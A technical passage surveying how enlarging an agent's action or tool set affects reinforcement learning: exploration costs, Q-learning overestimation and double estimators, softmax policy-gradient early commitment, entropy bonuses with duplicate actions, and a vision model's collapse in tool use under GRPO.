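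The pretrained model therefore wastes few trials on new tools it isn't in the habit of calling, but it may also fail to discover that one of them is useful. If the model calls a valuable new tool in only one of 10,000 attempts, and training samples eight attempts per prompt, the tool appears about once in 1,250 prompts. Even then, the model learns to use it only if that call leads to a better result.

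### Which added buttons slowed game-playing agents

A game's original controls usually give an agent too many actions. Kanervisto and colleagues found that all the top participants in the Doom and Minecraft competitions they examined changed the action space. Doom's interface offers 38 buttons and five continuous controls, but the winner of one competition track used only six actions. These choices show what practitioners believed, but the winners' systems differed in many other ways, so Kanervisto and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, mostly with PPO. The agents date from 2020 and were small by current standards.

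Their simplest test, Get-To-Goal, places a player and a goal at random in a flat, bounded area. The agent sees the direction of the goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it before time runs out. They added directions of movement, spaced evenly around a circle, in one series of experiments and actions that did nothing in another. They also compared a discrete format, in which the agent picks one action from a list at each step, with a multi-discrete format, in which it decides separately whether to press each button.

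Agents with the multi-discrete format coped better as the number of actions grew. For bogus actions, this is because every bogus action an agent picks from a single list uses up a step. With separate buttons, the agent can press a bogus button and a movement button in the same step. But the format made little difference in the commercial games, except in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the multi-discrete agent scored almost a quarter higher than the others.

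Agents in Get-To-Goal also learned more slowly as Kanervisto and colleagues added useful-looking backward and sideways movements to tank-style controls (turning and driving forward). This happened in both formats. An agent that can turn and drive forward can already reach any point, so the new movements added little.

More buttons did help in the two harder Doom scenarios that Kanervisto and colleagues used. In one, the agent has to collect medical kits in a maze to survive, and in the other, it fights enemies that appear at random. With the smallest set of buttons, the agent could only move forward, turn left and, in the fight, shoot. Larger sets added turning right, then moving backward, then stepping sideways.

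This is probably because the added buttons shortened the sequences the agent had to find. An agent that can only turn left must turn almost a full circle to face something slightly to its right. With a button for turning right, it needs only one or two presses, like the second route in the ten-step example. The agent has one more action to explore, but it needs far fewer correct decisions in a row.

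In the strategy game StarCraft II, the effect of removing actions depended on the task. The game has hundreds of basic commands, and settings such as screen coordinates can bring the number of possible actions into the billions. On four small tasks, Kanervisto and colleagues compared the full set of commands with the minimal set needed for optimal play. Both versions hid commands that were unavailable at the time. The minimal set made no difference when the agent had to collect minerals with two soldiers or fight a group of enemies. It made learning much faster when the agent had to build up an economy. When the agent had to produce as many soldiers as possible, the minimal set also led to a much better final result.

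In those last two tasks, the agents with fewer commands did better from the beginning of training, when they were still acting at random. They had this early advantage because random sequences of the necessary commands were more likely to earn rewards, not because they learned better. Having fewer commands probably helped most in these tasks because production requires several steps in the right order, and each irrelevant command delays the next step.

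Kanervisto and colleagues conclude from all these results that developers should start with only the necessary actions and add others back once the agent can learn. Their Doom results show that a developer can easily misjudge which actions are necessary, because the smallest set of buttons was enough in principle to complete every task.

### When the new actions are mostly near-copies

*Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, from 2019, tests much larger numbers of actions in a maze. The agent has n thrusters spaced evenly around it and decides which to switch on. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations counts as a separate action, so the 4, 8 and 12 thrusters used in the paper give 16, 256 and 4,096 actions. The agent loses a little reward at every step, gains 100 at the goal and has at most 150 steps to get there.

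The standard policy-gradient agent got worse with each increase, although it had far fewer distinct movements to learn than actions. Thrusters on opposite sides cancel out, so if all are equally strong, the 16 combinations produce only 9 different movements, the 256 produce 81, and the 4,096 produce 361. With 12 thrusters, each movement can be produced by about eleven actions on average, and the standard agent had to discover separately that these actions were equivalent.

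A modified agent did about equally well with 16, 256 and 4,096 actions. It picks a point in a small continuous space, and a learned function converts that point into an action. To train the function, the agent predicts which action caused each change in its position. This places actions with similar effects close together, so a reward for one also encourages its neighbours. The training needs no rewards, so the agent can start learning which actions are similar before it first reaches the goal.

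The maze therefore isolates the effect of the number of actions better than most experiments, but it is a favourable case because nearly all the new actions resemble old ones. The result shows that a suitable learner can avoid most of the extra trials that such actions would otherwise require. Such a learner would gain less if each new action did something entirely different. The improvement may also not be due to exploration alone, because the modified agent learned fewer of its parameters from noisy reward signals.

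### A few more choices, or many

Somewhere between the small button sets of Get-To-Goal and the thousands of actions in the maze, adding actions may stop helping. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDEN*, looked at this in a survival game. The agent has to hunt pigs for meat, fetch water and make torches to see at night. If it does nothing, it dies after a fixed time. The basic version has nine actions, and simple rules fill in the details. For instance, "attack" always targets the nearest prey, and "consume" uses meat if the agent is hungry or water if it is thirsty.

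Chen and colleagues then let PPO agents make some of these choices. In separate versions, the agent could decide which of several pigs to attack, whether to eat or drink, what to collect, or what to pick up, and another version allowed all of these choices. Agents tended to do better with a few more choices but worse with many. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to useful combinations that the automatic rules had excluded, and the losses to the rapid growth in the number of combinations.

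The reward also affected which choices helped. With a reward only for eating and drinking, agents did best when they could choose what to collect. The automatic rule sometimes made them gather wood for torches, while agents that chose for themselves could ignore torches and concentrate on water. With a more detailed reward for every step, this choice made no significant difference. Under that reward, agents did poorly when they could choose what to pick up or had all the choices at once. Chen and colleagues suspect that the hand-written reward misled the agents.

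The survival game changes one kind of choice at a time, which makes its results easier to interpret than a comparison of two complete sets of controls. But an agent that decides for itself whether to eat or drink also has to learn a rule that the designers built into the basic version. Some of the extra trials that the larger versions need therefore go toward learning such rules.

### What Doom's full controls add

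Tomilin and colleagues compared Doom's full controls, which have 864 button combinations and continuous aiming, with reduced sets of 6 to 54 actions. They trained agents on the easiest level of each scenario using PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO designed to maximize reward while keeping harm, such as damage from falls, within a limit. It subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward and raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

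| Scenario | Task | Reward, reduced controls | Reward, full controls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Deliver weapons | 7.51 | 4.97 | −34% |
| Volcanic Venture | Gather items, avoid lava | 42.40 | 26.43 | −38% |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | 36.37 | 24.96 | −31% |
| Collateral Damage | Hit distant targets | 29.09 | 14.03 | −52% |
| Precipice Plunge | Climb down a cave | 147.24 | 40.84 | −72% |

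The agents stayed within their harm budgets with both sets of controls, so those with the full controls were not giving up reward for greater safety. The loss of reward is large in every scenario in the table. This is some of the clearest evidence that extra actions can lead an agent to a worse policy, but it is much weaker evidence about why.

The number of actions explains little of the pattern. Precipice Plunge lost the most, even though it has the largest set of reduced controls, with 54 actions. Collateral Damage has one of the smallest, with three buttons, so its number of actions increased more, but it lost less. The agent's network also makes a separate choice for each group of buttons instead of picking from a list of 864 items, and this format worked well with added actions in Get-To-Goal.

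Continuous aiming may have done more of the harm. When Kanervisto and colleagues replaced the turn buttons in Doom with continuous mouse control, their agents learned only in the simplest scenario. The results for Collateral Damage are consistent with this. In that scenario the agent stands still and only has to aim and fire, and Tomilin and colleagues kept the comparison fair by blocking movement in the full controls too. The full controls therefore added mostly continuous aiming and buttons of little use, yet the reward still fell by half.

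The harm budget is another possible cause. In Precipice Plunge, a random jump or sidestep can end in a damaging fall. If the full controls offer more ways to fall, they lead to more harm early in training, which raises the penalty and may teach the agent not to move. Even with the reduced controls, PPO-Lagrangian earned only 147 in this scenario, while another variant of PPO earned about 232 and stayed within the budget. A better algorithm might therefore lose less with the full controls.

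Training was also limited to 500 million steps in the benchmark's main experiments, so the agents with the full controls might have caught up with more training. To find the cause, a researcher could start from the reduced controls and add first buttons that do nothing, then sidesteps and quick turns, then continuous aiming. Repeating the series without the harm budget, and for several times as long, would separate the effect of exploration from the effects of the penalty and the training limit.

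## Errors in estimated action values

An agent that has tried every action many times can still choose badly, because its estimates of their values contain errors. In Q-learning, adding actions makes these errors more harmful. Each update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

Suppose a state has two actions, both truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.5, because it is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise. This upward bias is called overestimation. With four such actions, the highest estimate is −1 only one time in sixteen, so it averages 0.875.

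Thrun and Schwartz were the first to analyse the problem in Q-learning, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They assumed that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. If all n actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of ε·(n − 1)/(n + 1). This average never exceeds ε, whereas normally distributed errors have no upper limit.

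| Actions, all truly worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate, normal errors with variance 1 | Average of the highest estimate, even errors between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 |

Each further action adds less to the bias than the one before. However, the table is for errors of a fixed size, and with a fixed training budget the errors also grow as actions are added. Suppose the agent has 400 trials and the rewards have a variance of 1. With four actions, it can try each 100 times, so its averages are typically off by 0.1 and the highest is about 0.10 too high. With 20 actions, it can try each only 20 times, so the typical error is 0.22 and the highest average is about 0.42 too high, roughly four times the bias with four actions.

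The bias also depends on what the new actions do. Thrun and Schwartz point out that it is largest when all actions are equally good and disappears when the best action is so much better than the others that no error could make another action look better. An action that obviously ruins the episode therefore adds almost no bias. A duplicate action always ties with its original, so it adds as much bias as any action can, even though duplicating every action leaves random search unaffected. Finer-grained movements add nearly as much, because many of them lead to places of about equal value.

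These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a result without that assumption. Suppose m actions all have the true value V, the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and the average squared error is C, which is greater than zero. Then:

highest estimate ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

This minimum shrinks as m grows, but that doesn't show that more actions help, because the minimum describes the most favourable arrangement of errors. With 18 actions and C = 1, the minimum is 0.24, and it occurs only when seventeen estimates are each 0.24 too high and one is 4.12 too low. To see what typically happens, van Hasselt and colleagues drew independent normal errors for different numbers of actions and found that the bias in a single Q-learning update rose with the number of actions.

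They also showed that overestimation can occur without random rewards. For each of ten equally good actions, they fitted a curve to exact values at a sample of states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched the values at the sampled states perfectly but overestimated more elsewhere, so using a larger network won't reliably reduce overestimation.

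### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

Overestimation changes which actions the agent chooses only when it raises some estimates more than others, which can happen just because some states have more actions than others. Suppose an agent can go left to a room with two actions, both worth 0.5, or right to a room with 18 actions, all worth 0. With normal errors of variance 1 and γ = 0.9, the average estimate is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.56) = 0.96 for going left and 0.9 × 1.82 = 1.64 for going right, so the agent will tend to choose the worse room. If both rooms had 18 actions, the average estimate for going left would be 2.09, and the agent would tend to choose correctly.

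Lee, Hu and He (2021) warn in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* about the case where different states offer different actions. An agent that usually takes the highest-valued action will keep heading for the states whose values it overestimates most, which also harms its exploration.

The error also builds up as the agent passes values back from each state to the one before. In the grid world, the move into the goal is worth 1. From two moves away, the first move should be worth 0.9. If the maximum is always 0.15 too high, the agent estimates that move's value as 0.9 × (1 + 0.15) = 1.035. From three moves away, the estimate is 0.9 × (1.035 + 0.15) = 1.07 instead of 0.81. An agent next to the goal therefore values stepping back at 1.07 and entering the goal at 1, so it steps back.

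Thrun and Schwartz give the general formula. If the maximum is too high by c at every step, the estimate for a move that leaves k more moves to make is:

γ^k + c·(γ + γ² + … + γ^k)

The first term is the true value, which shrinks with distance from the goal, and the second is the accumulated error, which grows with distance. Estimates start to rise with distance once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). With γ = 0.9, this happens when c is above 0.11. For evenly spread errors, that corresponds to an ε above 0.185 with four actions, but above only 0.124 with 18. This is a worst case, because it assumes all actions are equally good at every step.

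Neighbouring states on a long route have nearly equal values, so a single small error at the start can be enough to put them in the wrong order. For an agent that has learned the rest of the route correctly, Thrun and Schwartz calculated how large ε can be before they would expect Q-learning to fail, even with the most favourable discount factor. For a route of length ten, the limit falls from 0.130 with two actions to 0.072 with four and 0.048 with twenty. For a route of length 100 and twenty actions, it is 0.004.

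Their experiments used a simulated robot with five actions that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Learning with the most successful type of estimator failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. With one of the less successful types, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. The experiments support the general account, but they didn't test the predicted effect of adding actions because the number of actions was fixed.

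If the agent stores its action values in a table and gets enough experience of every action, the errors eventually vanish, but this can take very long. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated a roulette player who could bet a dollar in 170 ways or walk away, which makes 171 actions. A bet loses about five cents on average, while walking away ends the game and is worth exactly 0. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of step sizes lowered the estimates to about $9.60, which is still far too high. The error was almost the same for every bet, so it hardly affected the choice between bets. But it made betting look better than walking away, which leads to no further state whose value the agent could overestimate.

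### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B. Each experience updates only one of them, at random. To update Q_A, the agent looks up the best action a* in the next state according to Q_A, but takes that action's value from Q_B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α·[r + γ·Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a)]

An action may have the highest estimate in Q_A by luck, but Q_B is learned from different experience, so its estimate for that action is as likely to be too low as too high. In the example with two worthless actions, the average estimate becomes 0 instead of 0.5.

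Double estimation can instead make values too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and Q_A ranks them wrongly a quarter of the time. The value the agent takes from Q_B then averages 0.75, although the best action is worth 1. Van Hasselt proved that, with unbiased and independent estimates, the result is never too high on average and is too low whenever the agent might pick an inferior action. Adding inferior actions gives the agent more chances to pick one.

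Van Hasselt and colleagues later adapted the idea to deep Q-networks (DQNs), which already keep an older copy of the main network, called the target network. Their algorithm, Double DQN, picks the action with the main network and takes its value from the target network. The original DQN had overestimated its results in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell when its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN raised the median score across the games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It did worse than the original DQN in some games, and the original played Pong very well despite overestimating, so the bias is not always harmful.

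Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of its network, which shares many of the network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of value estimates on different samples of experience but had them share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Two fully separate networks often underestimated and did slightly worse overall than the version with shared layers. When each separate network also had its own store of experience, the estimates fell further and performance dropped substantially. Reducing overestimation can therefore make performance worse overall if it leaves each network with less to learn from. Nagarajan and colleagues gave their agents all 18 actions in every game, so they did not measure how the bias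 depends on the number of actions.

### Learning about one action from another

Extra actions also do more damage if the agent has to learn about each of them separately. A DQN generalises across states because it takes the state as its input. Similar states tend to get similar estimates, so experience in one state improves the estimates in others. Generalising across actions would mean that experience with one action improves the estimates for similar actions in the same state. A DQN has no obvious mechanism for this, because each action has its own output and is not part of the input.

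*Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*, the 2022 paper with the pendulum task, measured how well a DQN generalises across actions by comparing it with an "oracle" that knows which actions are alike. After the agent takes action a, the oracle updates every action b in proportion to its similarity K(a,b), which runs from 0 for unrelated actions to 1 for copies:

Q(s,b) ← Q(s,b) + α·K(a,b)·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,b)]

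With five copies of every action, the plain DQN learned more slowly than the oracle on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, but it took at most twice as long. It should have taken about five times as long if it had learned about each copy separately, so it must have generalised across copies to some extent. In the pendulum task, five copies made no clear difference, fifteen slowed learning, and only fifty caused the lasting loss described earlier. The oracle did no worse with copies on any of the three tasks.

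Other additions were harder to deal with. When the researchers added weaker versions of each push on the pendulum, learning took about twice as long, even with the oracle. They also added buttons that carried out one of the original actions at random. These slowed learning on all three tasks, and on two of them the oracle did worse than the plain DQN. The researchers suspect this happened because the oracle treated all the random buttons as alike, although two presses can have opposite effects.

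In six Atari games, the researchers started with the actions each game needs and enlarged the set in three ways. Using all 18 actions hurt performance in most of the games, and so did including five copies of each needed action. Adding actions that do nothing hurt only in Ms. Pac-Man. Wasted exploration can't easily explain this pattern, because do-nothing actions waste steps and copies don't. The number of actions can't fully explain it either, because in a game that needs six actions, the researchers added twelve that do nothing, which gave the same total of 18 as the full set.

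Kanervisto and colleagues found no such loss on average with all 18 actions, but they mostly used PPO, which does not take a maximum over action values. These different results would be expected if overestimation caused the loss, though DQN and PPO differ in many other ways, and the two groups tested different sets of games.

The 2022 paper gives two explanations for why duplicates do harm, overestimation and noisier updates to the network as the number of outputs grows, but it tests neither. The oracle's success doesn't distinguish between them, because the oracle changes several things at once. It gives all copies the same update, which makes their errors similar and so reduces the overestimation from taking the maximum, but it also gives each output far more training. A cleaner test would keep the separate updates and only replace the maximum with a double estimator. If the loss from fifty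 copies then disappeared, overestimation would be the cause.

### A shortlist for large action spaces

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured how the biases of Q-learning and double Q-learning grow with the number of actions. They used a bandit in which every arm (action) gives an average reward of 0, with a standard deviation of 10. Every action leads back to the same state, and γ is 0.95, so the correct value of every action is 0. The table gives the highest value each algorithm had learned by the end, averaged over 1,000 runs.

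| Arms | Q-learning | Double Q-learning | Shortlist of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.64 | −27.37 | −8.79 |
| 40 | 32.84 | −40.23 | −20.14 |
| 60 | 36.72 | −48.87 | −28.87 |
| 80 | 39.60 | −53.48 | −34.90 |

The errors are so large because each update computes the state's value partly from its own previous estimate. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an error of 2 at every update adds up to 40.

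Double Q-learning's poor result here is surprising, because van Hasselt's proof implies no bias when all actions are equally good. The likely reason is that the agent chooses which arms to try. An arm whose first rewards happen to be low gets few further trials, so its estimate stays low, while an arm whose first rewards happen to be high gets more trials and its estimate falls back. This makes the estimates biased, whereas the proof requires unbiased ones. In the roulette simulation, where every action was updated in every round, double Q-learning did not underestimate much.

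In Li and colleagues' own algorithm, the agent uses one table to pick the K best actions, then takes the highest value the other table gives any of them. With K = 1, this is double Q-learning, which underestimates. If K equals the number of actions, the algorithm takes an ordinary maximum and overestimates. For values of K in between, the two biases can nearly cancel. With 80 arms, the result was −0.62 for K = 6 and 7.88 for K = 8. The best K rises with the number of arms, from 3 with 20 arms to 6 with 80, so a developer who adds actions has to tune it again. K must also be a whole number, so it can only be adjusted coarsely. With 40 arms, the result jumped from −2.35 at K = 4 to 3.93 at K = 5.

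Li and colleagues also tested a deep-learning version on six small video games, after multiplying the number of actions by 20 in five of them and by 40 in the sixth. It scored higher than all eight competing algorithms in every game. In Asterix, for example, it scored 8.60 and the next best scored 5.61. But they tried seven values of K in each game and reported the best result, while each competitor ran with a single recommended setting. The choice of K matters a great deal, as the score in Asterix was only 0.98 with K = 2.

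The same tests ran both DQN and Double DQN with the enlarged action sets, which is close to the missing comparison for duplicates. Double DQN, which partly corrects overestimation, did better than DQN in only two of the six games. Either the correction is too weak for so many actions, or overestimation isn't the main source of the harm.

### Algorithms that take no maximum

Many algorithms estimate values without taking a maximum. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of valuing the next state in a small decision problem with random noise added to the values. One used the highest action value, as Q-learning does, and the other used the average over the actions, weighted by how likely the policy was to choose each. Using the maximum led to faster learning, but the values settled too high. With the average,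 the errors largely cancelled out, but learning was slower because the values could rise only after the policy had improved.

This test added new noise at every calculation, so the policy could not adapt to it. In a real agent, errors last longer, and the policy shifts towards the actions that the agent overrates. The average then moves closer to a maximum, and some of the bias returns.

PPO is less exposed to this problem because its critic usually estimates one value per state instead of one per action, so an added action doesn't add another noisy estimate. GRPO has no critic, and the advantages within a group always add up to zero. A lucky attempt can still get more credit than it deserves, but GRPO doesn't estimate state values, so this can't inflate the values of earlier states. The figures for 2, 4, 18 and 100 actions therefore don't show how many tools a language model trained with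 GRPO can handle.

Poor generalisation across actions can affect any of these algorithms. It affected the policy-gradient agent in the thruster maze, even though that agent did not take a maximum over estimated action values. A language model has an advantage here because its input includes a description of each tool. If two search tools have similar descriptions, what the model learns about one may carry over to the other, through the same mechanism that lets a DQN generalise across states.

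## Early commitment to a few actions

PPO and GRPO can settle on the wrong action even though they avoid the bias that comes from taking a maximum over action values. A policy-gradient agent learns about an action only by taking it, and it becomes less likely to take that action each time another one does well. If a mediocre action earns reward early, the agent may almost stop trying a better one before learning how much reward the better one gives.

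### Why a softmax policy stops trying actions

Take a bandit with a softmax policy, where r(a) is the average reward of action a and J is the expected reward, the sum of π(a)·r(a) over all actions. Raising the preference h(a) raises π(a) at a rate of π(a)·(1 − π(a)) and lowers each other probability π(b) at a rate of π(a)·π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives the gradient:

∂J/∂h(a) = π(a)·r(a) − π(a)·Σ π(b)·r(b) = π(a)·(r(a) − J)

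The term in brackets is the action's advantage. It is multiplied by π(a), so an action with a probability of 0.1% gets a hundredth of the push it would get at 10% with the same advantage.

Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.9, and the agent follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.4. If the better action starts with a probability of 10%, its probability takes about 170 updates to reach 50%. It takes about 1,350 updates from 1% and about 12,700 from 0.1%.

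Real agents estimate the gradient from sampled actions, so luck can push the better action down to such levels. Worthless actions make the first few samples matter more. With two worthless actions added to the pair and equal starting probabilities, the average reward is 0.475, so the action worth 0.9 has an advantage of 0.425. If the agent samples it first, one update with α = 2 makes it 2.3 times as likely as the best action. With eighteen worthless actions, the average reward is only 0.095, the advantage is 0.805, and the same update makes it five times as likely. The best action has an equal chance of being sampled first. By lowering the average reward, the worthless actions increase the advantage of both good actions, so the agent commits to whichever of the two it samples first.

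An added action is at a greater disadvantage if it helps only after practice. In the grid world, "dig" is part of the best policy, but its average advantage is negative early on, so training lowers its probability. If that probability falls from 20% to 5%, the agent digs three times in a row once in 8,000 tries instead of once in 125. Similarly, in option-critic, a method for learning options, a sub-policy can stop learning once the agent no longer selects it.

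### How slow the recovery can be

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved how fast a softmax agent approaches the best action in a bandit. They assume exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4. If c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far, then after t updates:

best reward − expected reward ≤ 5/(t·c²)

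The square arises in the proof because the gradient is at least c times the remaining error, and each update improves the expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient. The bound is pessimistic because it applies the lowest probability to the whole run. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, a tenfold lower starting probability made the recovery about ten times as long, rather than a hundred.

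If the agent starts with equal probabilities for K actions, the best action's probability never falls below 1/K, and the bound on the error after t updates becomes 5K²/t. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then takes 800 updates with four actions, 3,200 with eight and 20,000 with twenty. Doubling the number of actions quadruples the number of updates needed for the guarantee, even though the agent has exact gradients and doesn't need to explore.

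Mei and colleagues also show that any argument of this kind must depend on the best action's probability. For example, if three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy chooses the best one with probability 0.2%, its expected reward is almost a point below the best reward. But the gradient is at most 0.003, so the updates are small enough that the agent appears to have nearly finished learning.

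Sampled rewards make the problem worse. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves an upper bound on regret that grows with k·log k for k actions, so going from four actions to eight triples the bound at a given step size. The guarantee requires a very small step size, below about 0.000008 for four actions, 10,000 rounds and gaps between the best action and the others that range from 0.1 to 1. To show why small steps matter, Lattimore describes a case where one action is best, another is nearly as good and the rest are worthless. If the step size is too large relative to the square of the gap between the two good actions, the agent can keep losing reward in proportion to that gap, even over very long runs.

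The convergence proof in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* assumes exact gradients. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a bandit agent with sampled rewards also eventually finds the best action, with any constant step size. But in its experiments with four actions, large steps made the policy commit quickly to one action. The gradient then became small, and the reward stayed flat for a long time.

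With many states, the wait can be so long that eventual convergence has no practical value. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task in which softmax policy gradient needs at least this many updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07:

(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The agent has exact gradients, starts with equal probabilities for all actions and is equally likely to begin in any state, so the delay isn't caused by noisy gradients or a bad start. The theorem assumes a discount factor above 0.96, a very large number of states and a step size below (1 − γ)²/5.

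The task is a chain of key states. In each one, the best action pays off only after the agent has learned to act well elsewhere in the chain, and until then training makes that action less likely. The number of updates needed to learn a state is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

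No state in this task has more than three actions, so early commitment doesn't require a large action space. The theorem also doesn't show how common such tasks are, because Li and colleagues designed theirs to be hard. They contrast ordinary policy gradient with natural policy gradient, the method underlying PPO, which needs a number of updates that doesn't depend on the number of states. For a softmax policy, the natural gradient update uses the advantage without the factor π(a), so a rare action gets as large a push as a common one with the same advantage. But that result also assumes exact advantages. A real PPO agent has to take an action to estimate its advantage, so it has little data on rare actions.

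### Entropy bonuses and duplicate actions

The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a)·log π(a), times a temperature τ, to the expected reward. This is like adding −τ·log π(a) to each action's reward, so actions the policy rarely picks get a larger bonus. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the distance to the optimum of this combined objective shrinks exponentially with the number of updates t, whereas without the bonus the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

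However, the policy that maximizes the combined objective does not have the highest expected reward, and duplicate actions can widen the gap. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0 and τ is 0.5. With probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ), as before, the agent chooses the good action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If it has ten copies of the bad action instead of one, that probability falls to e²/(e² + 10), or about 42%, which cuts the expected reward by more than half.

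Together, n copies of an action get the same probability as a single action with an extra reward of τ·log n. At a temperature of 0.5, ten copies of the worse action are equivalent to an extra reward of 1.15, which outweighs the good action's lead of 1. Ten copies of the good action would instead raise its total probability to 98.7%. If every action has the same number of copies, the effects cancel out.

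*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) tests unequal duplication with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. The agent starts in the bottom-right corner of a grid of four rooms and has 100 steps to reach a goal in the top-left corner. It has one action each for up, down and left, and n copies of "right". As n grew, the SAC agent stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting point.

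With 35 copies, a policy that treats all 38 actions equally goes right 92% of the time. Until the agent finds the goal, it has only the entropy bonus to maximise, and the bonus favours this policy. To fix this, Baram and colleagues reward variety in the next state instead of in the action. Their method adds together the probabilities of actions that lead to the same state before calculating the bonus. In the example with ten copies, this would restore the good action's probability to 88%. The agent learns which actions are equivalent in much the same way as the modified agent in the thruster maze. With this method, it reached the goal despite the copies.

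On simulated robots, the same change helped considerably when rewards were rare but made little difference when the agent got a reward at every step. Redundant actions probably do less harm when rewards are frequent because the agent soon has rewards to guide it, not just entropy.

At any given point in a language model's response, almost every token is a bad choice, so an entropy bonus spreads probability over a very large number of bad actions. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a limit on the resulting loss. If only one response is optimal, the limit includes the term λ·H·log|A|, where λ is the weight of the bonus, H is the length of the response and |A| is the number of possible tokens. For the same λ and H, this term is about four times as large with 128,000 tokens as with the 18 actions of an Atari game. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the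 bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

Length makes the problem worse because one bad token can spoil everything after it. If the bonus adds a 0.1% chance of a bad token at each step, 97% of 32-token responses avoid one, but only 60% of 512-token responses do. *TRE* (2026) found a similar pattern: a very small bonus produced clear gains at a length of 32 but none at 512. The bonus also needs careful tuning. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a weight of 0.005 made the output of a 7-billion-parameter maths model far too random, while 0.001 did not. Shen's remedy calculates entropy only over the tokens to which the model already gives the highest probability, and adjusts the weight during training. It beat the standard methods on several maths benchmarks, although *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes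 that other researchers have got strong results without any entropy bonus.

A new tool doesn't enlarge the vocabulary, so it doesn't add to this token-level problem. But the model can still commit early to either calling the tool or answering directly, as it can with any two actions.

### A visual agent that stopped using its tool

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model called Mini-o3 to answer questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes in photographs, such as which of two objects a man is facing. The model could answer directly or first zoom in on part of the image. Earlier training had taught it to zoom, and it did so in about 20% of its attempts. It answered 54.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly before the new training, which used a version of GRPO and 1,200 questions.

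| Training | Attempts that used the tool, start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Same reward, tool banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Extra reward for using the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy rose but the model almost stopped using its tool, which Kim and colleagues call tool-use collapse. They suspect that training favours direct answers because an attempt with the tool takes more steps, all of which have to go well. Their version of GRPO reduced the usual bias towards short attempts and did not count attempts that ran out of turns as failures, so those two causes can't fully explain the decline. Another possible cause is that tool calls in failed attempts receive negative credit.

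Once the model rarely uses a tool, GRPO has little chance to correct the decline. Suppose the model makes a group of eight attempts at each question. If 20% of attempts use the tool, about 83% of groups contain at least one that does. At 2%, only about 15% do. GRPO cannot compare using the tool with answering directly in the remaining groups.

Banning the tool gave a result 1.1 points worse than letting the model abandon it. Kim and colleagues infer that using the tool early helps the model learn to answer without it later. The difference is too small to support much by itself, and the ban also forced the model to give up an existing habit from the first step. The runs with the entropy bonus are stronger evidence. The bonus raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the model had the tool and lowered it by 0.3 points when it didn't, so the benefit seems to depend on having a tool to explore with.

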